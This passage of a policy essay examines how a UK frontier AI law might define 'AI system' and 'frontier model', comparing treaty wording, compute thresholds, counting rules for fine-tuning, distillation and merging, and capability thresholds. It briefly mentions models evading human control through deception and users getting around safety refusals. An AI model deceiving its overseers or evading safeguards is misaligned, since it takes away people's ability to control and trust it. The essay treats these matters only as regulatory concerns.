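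The choice of method matters more when a court decides whether to consult the Explanatory Report. If the statute repeats the treaty's words, the judge starts with the statute and its purpose. The judge may read the report as background, particularly if the government's notes to the bill name Article 2 as the source, but need not follow it. If the statute refers to the treaty, the judge has to interpret the treaty by international rules, which give weight to its purpose and allow preparatory material. *Fothergill v Monarch Airlines* (1980) concerned an air travel treaty set out in a schedule to a statute. The House of Lords accepted that judges could consult the record of the negotiations if it was public and clearly settled the point.

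A statute that refers to the treaty definition would also bring in the French text, which is as authoritative as the English. The French text has "système automatisé" (an automated system) for "machine-based system", and "déduit", which is closer to "deduces", for "infers". The Council of Europe corrected the French text in April 2025, after the UK had signed. A lawyer with a weak case could exploit these differences, but would have much less to argue about if the statute repeated the English words.

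Repeating the treaty's words is therefore the best of the three methods for a frontier AI law. The drafter can also leave out the second sentence of Article 2, on autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU and California both turned part of that sentence into a condition, which made their definitions harder to read.

### Where the treaty does not fit

The biggest mismatch is that the treaty defines AI systems, while the duties in a frontier AI law mostly concern models. Suppose a developer licenses one model to 2,000 companies, and each builds a product on it. There are then 2,000 AI systems but only one AI model. A duty to test every powerful "AI system" would fall on the 2,000 companies, most of which cannot inspect the weights, whereas a duty to test the "AI model" would fall on the developer, which can. The treaty's wording could also miss some models altogether. Weights on a company's servers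 are what a thief would want, but if they have no interface yet, they are arguably not a system.

California tried to solve this by changing the label. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill from 2024, used almost the same OECD-style wording to define "artificial intelligence". SB 53 uses it to define an "artificial intelligence model". The definition still describes a "system", so under the AGORA text a model is a kind of system. Other parts of the act assume the opposite. One provision deals with harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", which makes little sense if the model already includes the software around it. A court could work out the intended meaning, because a foundation model must be something that a developer has trained. A British drafter can avoid the problem by defining both "model" and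 "system" and stating how they are related.

The treaty also has a different purpose, which is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to paragraph 12 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the treaty is not intended to regulate AI technologies as such, and paragraph 25 ties the definition to systems that could interfere with those values. Suppose a frontier model helped criminals destroy a billion pounds' worth of computer equipment without injuring anyone. If the statute defined AI by reference to the treaty, the developer might argue that the law did not apply because the definition covers only systems that threaten human rights. The argument is not strong, since Article 2 contains no such limit, but Parliament can rule it out by stating the law's own purpose. The California text in AGORA sets out the harms that concern the legislature, including a single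 incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

Importing the exclusions in Article 3 along with the definition would do more damage, because a frontier AI law might then not apply to a model that its developer used in secret for a year. A drafter could import the exclusions by accident by referring to "AI systems to which the treaty applies". Saying that "AI system" has the same meaning as in the treaty would import only Article 2.

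California wrote its own rules on scope. The AGORA text of its act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The act's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion is much narrower than a general exemption for national security, and it does not release a developer from its duties.

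### A sample clause

The following clause repeats the treaty's words and deals with each misfit. It leaves the cut-off test to a schedule, which could set a compute threshold, a capability threshold, an entity-based test or a combination of these.

> (1) The purpose of this Act is to reduce the risk that frontier models will cause large-scale loss of life or comparable harm.
>
> (2) "AI system" means (the first sentence of Article 2, word for word, without the opening reference to the Convention).
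>
> (3) "AI model" means a set of weights produced by training, with the code needed to run them, that enables an AI system to infer how to generate outputs, or could do so if built into one.
>
> (4) "Frontier model" means a general-purpose AI model that meets the condition in Schedule 1.
>
> (5) The duties in this Act apply to a person who has trained, is training or intends to train a frontier model, whether or not anyone else can use it.
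>
> (6) This Act does not apply to anything that a public authority does with a frontier model to protect national security.

Subsection (1) replaces the treaty's human rights purpose. Subsection (3) separates the model from the system, and its last few words cover weights that nobody has yet put into a product. Subsection (5) reverses the treaty's research exclusion, and the words "intends to train" allow Parliament to require notice before training starts. Subsection (6), which is optional, would exempt an intelligence agency from the Act when it used a commercial model, but the company that trained the model would keep all its duties.

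The four invented models show how the clause works. The flagship meets subsections (2) to (4) both before and after release, provided Schedule 1 is well drafted. The translator is an AI model but fails subsection (4) because it is not general-purpose. Whether the clause covers the start-up's model depends entirely on Schedule 1. The university's virus-design model also fails subsection (4), because it can do only one thing. If Parliament is worried about epidemics, it will have to delete "general-purpose" or write a separate rule for biological models. The wording of Article 2 does not affect any of these results.

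### Whether the borrowing is worth it

Supporters of a shared definition can cite its benefits for trade and international cooperation. The OECD argues, in a post reproduced by The Living Library, that different countries' rules will work together more easily if all governments define AI in the same way. There are already signs of this in the Council of Europe's handbook on AI and human rights, which explains the treaty's terms partly by citing the OECD's memorandum and the European Commission's guidelines.

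Cooperation is especially important for frontier AI because the developers are in several countries. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, recommend that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. To rely on those assurances, the British regulator would have to know that its own law covered the model tested abroad. That is a good argument for common terms, but mostly for common cut-off tests. If California and Britain agreed on what an AI system was but disagreed on which models were frontier models, a certificate from one would be of limited use to the other.

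Borrowing the definition might also make ratification slightly easier, since a later law implementing the treaty could use a term already in UK law. The benefit is small, because the UK may be able to ratify without defining AI in legislation. If a frontier AI law used the treaty's words, a minister could also misleadingly present it as a step towards implementing the treaty, even though it would do nothing for someone whose local council used a faulty program to refuse them benefits. The sample clause therefore does not mention the treaty. In its notes to the bill, the government could give the source of the words and explain that the bill does not implement the treaty.

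The hope that familiar words will mean fewer court cases is only partly justified. A judge could consult several official explanations of Article 2 and similar definitions, but would have fewer for a new definition written in Whitehall. However, the law firm Matheson, in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"*, found that the Commission's guidelines did not provide the certainty businesses had hoped for. Developers of leading models are also unlikely to argue in court that their products aren't AI, so the expensive disputes will be about the cut-off for "the most powerful" models.

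If Parliament wants a base definition, the British alternatives are weaker than the treaty's. The 2021 wording does not list content among AI's outputs, and its phrase "designed to approximate cognitive abilities" could lead to disputes over whether it covers a model that designs viruses, since no human mind does this in the same way. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) uses a definition from a UK consultation paper on civil liability, under which AI is technology that is autonomous and need not be machine-based. That may suit a court deciding who should pay for an accident, but it is not useful in a law about trained models.

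The strongest objection to borrowing the treaty definition is that a base definition may be unnecessary. If the drafter deleted subsection (2) of the sample clause and cut subsection (3) down to "a set of weights produced by training, with the code needed to run them", the law would cover the same frontier models. A climate simulation whose equations scientists had written by hand would still fall outside the law, however much computing it used, because nobody had trained it. The EU's AI Act takes this shorter route for its most powerful models. It regulates general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter and never defines "AI model".

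Parliament does not need Article 2 if every duty in the bill falls on the developer of a model. If the bill also deals with products, it needs a definition of "AI system", and the first sentence of Article 2 is the best one available. Such a bill might, for instance, require companies to report accidents involving chatbots built on a frontier model, or let evaluators test a model with its tools attached.

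## Drawing the line by training compute

In the sample clause, Schedule 1 defines which general-purpose models are frontier models, and it could consist of a single number. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all set that number at 10^26 operations of training compute, and the EU uses 10^25. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that developers can work out whether a planned model will meet it before they train the model. The main worry is that the threshold may exclude models the law is meant to cover. In December 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, disclosed that most of the models it released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 operations.

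### How a developer works out the figure

For a language model, engineers usually estimate training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. The computer first multiplies a number by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust the weight, which takes about four more. Many models send each token through only some of their weights, so the formula uses only the "active" parameters.

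Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training one with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The second model takes five times as much compute because it has twice as many active parameters and is trained on two and a half times as many tokens.

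A developer can check the answer against its hardware. Suppose it has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and they average 40% of that because they spend time waiting for data. Together they perform 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second and would finish training the larger model in about 87 days. At an average of 30%, they would complete only 9 × 10^25 operations in that time, which is below 10^26. A statute should therefore refer to the operations a developer performs or plans to perform, not to the theoretical capacity of its chips.

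### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The general threshold was about five times that amount, so the order targeted what Lord Vallance later called "models of tomorrow". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

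By then California's legislators had already borrowed the compute threshold. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the compute threshold and dropped the cost test.

New York's RAISE Act originally had the same two conditions as SB 1047, but the final version follows California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Governor Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law when it enacted SB 315. The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow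 California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In Congress, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act also uses 10^26, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it adds a revenue condition for every frontier developer. A federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, however, gives no compute figure and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

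South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The science ministry's notice for the decree sets the threshold for "high-performance AI" at a cumulative 10^26 FLOP (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). A draft notice on safety adds criteria based on risk, so meeting the compute threshold may not be enough (Baker Botts, *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*). Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry took the figure from a US national security memorandum and said that no model in the world yet met the standard. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, unless the ministry doubted the estimate or thought Grok-3 failed the other criteria.

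The EU's AI Act sets the lower figure, 10^25 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A model that exceeds it is presumed to belong in the Act's top tier, but the developer can contest this. The table applies each compute figure to the two models worked out above.

| Law or proposal | Compute figure | Status in December 2026 | 2.4 × 10^25 model | 1.2 × 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | In force | Above | Above |
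| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force | Below | Above |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Below | Above |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Enacted | Below | Above |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | Discussion draft | Below | Above |
| South Korea's decree | At least 10^26, with risk criteria | In force | Below | Above, if it meets the other criteria |

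Many laws share the 10^26 threshold mainly because legislators copied it from one another. This helps developers somewhat, because they can do one calculation for several governments. But the agreement among these laws is not independent evidence that models become dangerous at that level.

### What a compute threshold does well

SB 53 includes useful criteria for judging a cut-off test. According to the AGORA text, when California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

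Compute does very well on the first two points, since a developer plans its computing before it starts to train. Plans can change during training, and a run planned at 9.5 × 10^25 operations will cross 10^26 if the developer adds 6% more data. SB 53 deals with this by covering anyone who has begun training and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold.

The test also leaves out small companies, because computing is expensive. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for each of the chips described above, 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The 2.4 × 10^25 model would cost about $17 million and a model at the EU's threshold about $7 million. A start-up or university is very unlikely to reach 10^26 operations in a single training run unintentionally.

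Outsiders find it much harder to verify a model's training compute. Developers usually keep the figure secret for commercial reasons, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. Epoch AI can use the formula if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. Otherwise, it often estimates backwards from benchmark scores. When its researchers tried this on models with known totals, they were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell from the estimate whether the model had passed 10^26. To check, a regulator would need a legal power to inspect training records.

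### How many models will cross it

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers spend more on training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many. It first projects the size of the largest training run in each future year from trends in investment, chip performance and the length of runs. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as in the past, with some adjustment for how many developers will compete near the top. Finally, it draws samples from that distribution and counts the models above each threshold.

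If recent trends continued, the forecast was for about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If investment stalled after the data centres then under construction were finished, there would be about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment boomed and spread to more developers, there would be about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. The forecast includes only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for being notable, and it counts a base model and its later variants as one. The number of models with legal duties could therefore be higher.

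In 2025, other researchers used the same dataset to forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028, based on scenarios for how each year's new models would be distributed by training compute. Their 90% ranges were 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25. They also tested a moving threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date, which covered a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But to apply a moving threshold, a regulator must know the size of the largest run, which is often a trade secret.

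The start of 2027 is a few weeks away, and the projection of 30 models looks high. Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario may be closer. Even 30 frontier models would fit Labour's promise to regulate a "handful of companies" if they came from six developers.

### The same ability for less computing

A second trend works in the opposite direction. Researchers keep finding better training methods, so the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Suppose the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, and a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations in the year a law is passed is barely capable enough to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The table shows what it would take to reproduce that ability in later years, assuming chip rental prices stay constant.

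| Years after the law | Compute needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $70 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $8 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million |

After one year, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with compute well below California's threshold, and after three years, with compute below the EU's. The factor of three is an assumption, but a slower rate would only delay this result.

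Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. To cover only the models nearest the frontier, Parliament would have to raise a threshold of 10^26 to about 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. To keep covering models with the same dangerous ability, it would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 200, so no one can update a compute threshold sensibly without first deciding whether "most powerful" refers to rank or to ability.

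California's legislators anticipated part of this problem when they wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. They did not foresee that models at the frontier might also fall below the threshold.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses, and that many recent gains have come from better algorithms.

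Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but it must publish release reports and report serious safety incidents only for its frontier models. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving other foundation models. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

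Anthropic supported SB 53 and its threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that this figure was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOPs associated with leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said the proposed threshold could burden smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage.

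McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the first part of that objection, since some leading models were trained with less than ten times the proposed threshold. Others may still be far larger, because "most" allows exceptions. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for a model that is probably Claude Mythos 5. The worry about small developers would be a good reason to reject a 10^25 threshold used alone, but Anthropic's plan also limits coverage to companies with very large revenues or research budgets, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

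Like every other developer, Anthropic has an interest in how the law turns out. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to read as an attempt to burden rivals.

### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

When legislators chose these thresholds, developers spent nearly all their training compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In a joint essay, Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind put the share at 90–99% when the EU was drafting the AI Act. More pre-training reliably produced a better model. Three developments have since weakened the link between pre-training and model quality.

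The first is reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long attempts, and adjust its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. The joint essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's compute at 3.8 × 10^25, so the total would have risen to about 4.2 × 10^25 at most, and no law in the table would have treated the two models differently. Some of o1's gain also came from letting it work for longer on each question.

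Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published similar evidence in December 2026 in response to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed an industry speed limit based on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, at about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pre-training might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. A statute that counted only pre-training compute would create the same incentive.

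Adding the two kinds of training compute together avoids that incentive, but it still treats every operation as equally useful. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of Grok 4. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^26 operations in total, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

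The second development is that users can get more ability from a model after its training has ended. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the model with 200 billion active parameters performs 4 × 10^14 operations to answer a question in 1,000 tokens. If its operator lets it reason for 100,000 tokens, it performs a hundred times as many and will often give a better answer, but its training compute stays at 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Tools have a similar effect, and the joint essay cites Claude Code, which connects a Claude model to programming tools.

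The third is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The student learns much faster this way than it would from ordinary text. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's total unless the law requires it.

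Compute thresholds don't help with specialised models either. When Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 in 2025, it found none. The university's virus-design model in the invented market would almost certainly fall below every threshold in the table. The only American rule that might have covered it was the executive order's special threshold of 10^23, which ended with the order.

### What to count

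Since a developer close to the threshold can choose what to include in its total, the counting rules may matter as much as the threshold itself. SB 53 has two good counting rules. It covers "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to integer arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's total. It also counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" as well as the original training run. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer later adds 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

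That second rule causes trouble when one company trains a model and another modifies it. Lawfare, a legal commentary site, gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Qwen, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and the law counted all the compute that had gone into the model, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. If the law counted only Airbnb's own compute, companies that build on downloaded models could release near-frontier models with little oversight. Lawfare recommends that California count the cumulative total but narrow the definition of a frontier developer.

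Other drafters have set a separate compute threshold for modifications. SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a downloaded model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25, far more than any customer service project would use.

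The Commission's one-third limit leaves a gap, because a modification can use little compute and still greatly improve a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into R1-Zero. According to the joint essay by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers, this raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% and used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If a different company had done that work on a downloaded model, it would have stayed under the limit. Even a limit of one tenth might have missed training like that used for o1.

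Synthetic data is text that one model writes so that developers can train another on it. The EU counts the computing used to generate it, the Biden order did not, and California's SB 53 does not mention it. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, the joint essay estimates that generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much computing as pre-training. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another quarter of that for synthetic data would have a total of 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's rule. Under SB 53, it could argue that its total was still 9 × 10^25. Current rules also leave out the computing used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

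The training compute attributed to a distilled model depends on how much of the earlier computation is counted. Suppose the developer of the 1.2 × 10^26 model uses it as the teacher for a student with 50 billion active parameters and trains the student on 20 trillion tokens.

| What the rule counts | Student's total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
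| The above, plus running the teacher on the same tokens | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The rule in the last row would be hard to limit. The web is full of text written by chatbots, so the compute used to train every one of them could count towards a student's coursework model trained on web pages. The rule would also cover many small, cheap products that leading companies distil from their flagship models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 was narrower, covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The state dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition.

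Merging is the easiest loophole to miss. Developers can combine two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computing. If each model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the merged model is the product of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular, so a developer could argue that only one of the two models' training counts. The law should add the training compute of both models but count any shared training only once. If the developer built both from one base model that took 7 × 10^25 operations, and used another 10^25 on each, the correct total is 9 × 10^25, not 1.6 × 10^26.

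Developers also use a lot of computing on experiments to find the best way to train. These experiments improve the final model but don't directly contribute to its weights, and no one could say how much of an experiment belonged to which model. It is simpler to leave them out of the total and ask about them separately. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom made a similar recommendation, that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

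A British schedule could settle most of these questions in five subsections:

> (1) A model's training compute is the number of integer and floating-point operations that any person has carried out to produce its weights.
>
> (2) This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, generating data for any of them, and adapting and running any model that grades the results.
>
> (3) If the weights derive from those of one or more earlier models, the training compute includes that of each earlier model, but no operation counts twice.
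>
> (4) Training compute does not include the original training of a separate model that supplied data or acted as a teacher.
>
> (5) A person who modifies a model that someone else trained is not its developer unless the modification took more than one third of the earlier model's training compute.

Subsection (4) leaves open, by design, the gap shown in the middle row of the distillation table. Subsection (5) protects companies in Airbnb's position but leaves the gap that R1-Zero illustrates. Tighter counting rules could close either gap only by also covering many harmless models. Subsection (3) is also difficult to apply in practice, because a company that downloads a model may not know how much compute went into it. The regulator could publish compute figures for widely used models and let companies rely on them.

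### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. The joint essay by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers, which sets out many of them, suggests that a compute figure could be used to identify which models deserve scrutiny, rather than to predict exactly what they can do. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, prefers thresholds that combine compute with other measures to thresholds based on the developer. It considers every threshold certain to become obsolete, so it wants lawmakers to make definitions quick and easy to update.

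If the first duty is light, this is a good answer to the objection that a compute threshold covers harmless models. But dangerous models below the threshold would still never get tested, and after Anthropic's disclosure that is the more serious objection.

A filter should therefore be set low, and 10^26 now looks too high for a law meant to cover the leading models. At 10^25, the British regulator might have to handle 100 to 300 models by the end of 2028, if the forecasts are right. It could manage that if most models required only a brief notification, but not if each required a full safety evaluation. Even at 10^25, the filter would miss the virus-design model and could miss a capable student model, depending on how the law counted the teacher model's compute. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would bring in much of the AI industry, so a law meant to cover such models needs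 a way to identify them by what they can do.

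## Drawing the line by what a model can do

A capability threshold applies to a model because of what it can do in tests, regardless of how much computing went into training it. The university's virus-design model could meet such a threshold, and so could a frontier model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Drafters have tried four kinds: a score on general benchmarks, a distance behind the best model, a named dangerous ability, and an outcome the model could bring about. All four depend on testing, and in late 2026 two leading testing organisations reported that models were becoming harder to measure or monitor.

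### Scores on general benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. An early version of California's SB 1047 used general benchmarks as an alternative to its compute threshold, and the EU's test of "high-impact capabilities" can also rely on them, but neither text specifies a qualifying score. A score on any single benchmark would soon go out of date, because once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the results no longer show which model is better.

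An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer, because its keeper can add harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, works roughly like this. Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the known results to this formula:

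expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 174 should score about 60%, and one with an ability of 160 about 27%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary, so an ability score of 160 is meaningful only in its distance from other scores.

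In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI had reported in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

A statute could cover every general-purpose model that scores at least 160 on this index. The rule would be short, but a private research group could change who has legal duties by adding a benchmark or recalculating old results. Parliament could prevent that by naming one version of the index. That version would contain no benchmarks harder than those of 2026, so after a few years it would not distinguish well between the best models. A fixed threshold could still work, because it only requires the index to show whether a model has reached 160.

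### A distance behind the best model

A relative test avoids choosing a number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading developers, defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI that is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" in performance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, similarly counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

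To apply a one-year rule, a regulator has to convert a year into a difference in ability. On the Epoch index, a year corresponds to about 14 points. In the invented market, the flagship would score 174 in November 2026, so the threshold would be 174 − 14 = 160. The start-up's model is a year behind, so it would score about 160, at the threshold. The next table compares this moving threshold with a fixed one.

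| | November 2026 | November 2027, if the trend continues | November 2027, if progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 174 | 188 | 174 |
| Fixed threshold | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Threshold 14 points below the best score | 160 | 174 | 160 |
| Threshold at the best score of a year earlier | About 160 | 174 | 174 |

If the trend continues, by November 2027 the fixed threshold will cover models two years behind the best, and probably many more companies. The moving threshold will keep the group small by dropping older models. The law would stop covering a model that scores 165 after about four months, around March 2027, even though the model's abilities would be unchanged.

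If progress stops, the two versions of the moving threshold give different results. A gap of 14 points keeps the threshold at 160. A threshold set at the best score of a year earlier rises to 174 and covers only models level with the leader. The Forum's rule would cover even fewer. A single leader would still outperform every other year-old model, but two models tied for first place would not outperform each other, so neither would count. A law for the most powerful models might then cover none of them, although they would be as capable as before. Such a tie could easily happen, since Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

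The two versions can also differ when progress is fast. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, so the best score in November 2025 was probably somewhat below 160. A drafter who wants a relative test should therefore state the gap in points on a named index, and add a rule that no model stops being covered merely because a better one has appeared. With that rule, though, the test would cover a growing number of models, as a fixed threshold does.

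A better reason to move older models out of the strictest tier is that regulators have come to understand them. Under a relative test, models leave that tier because a competitor has released something better. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses "epistemic" definitions, which separate well-understood models from unfamiliar ones. The US Toxic Substances Control Act does something similar for chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new. An AI regulator could keep a list of models it had studied and apply the heaviest testing duties to all others. It would still need other rules for the listed models, because a well-understood model can be dangerous.

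### Named dangerous abilities

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The one that companies first had to use for reporting was the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The other was a capability threshold, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces in full. A model met it if it:

- was trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data);
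- had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- was applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
- performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks. The first was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and the third was evading human control through deception.

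Two parts of this definition are worth copying. The words about modification prevent a developer from escaping the law with a model that becomes dangerous after brief fine-tuning. The order also disregarded safeguards, so a model that could help to build a weapon counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse. That is sensible in a test of ability, because users often get around refusals, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

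The first three conditions are less useful because they exclude some dangerous models. The start-up's model can break into a corporate network, but it would fall outside the definition if it had only eight billion parameters. Distillation makes small, capable models like this more likely because it transfers a large model's abilities to a smaller one. The virus-design model would also fall outside the definition, because it was not trained on broad data and has only one use. It might not match the first example of a dangerous task either, since that example refers to non-experts. A model whose output only a trained virologist can use does not make the task easier for non-experts, though it may help the virologist a great deal.

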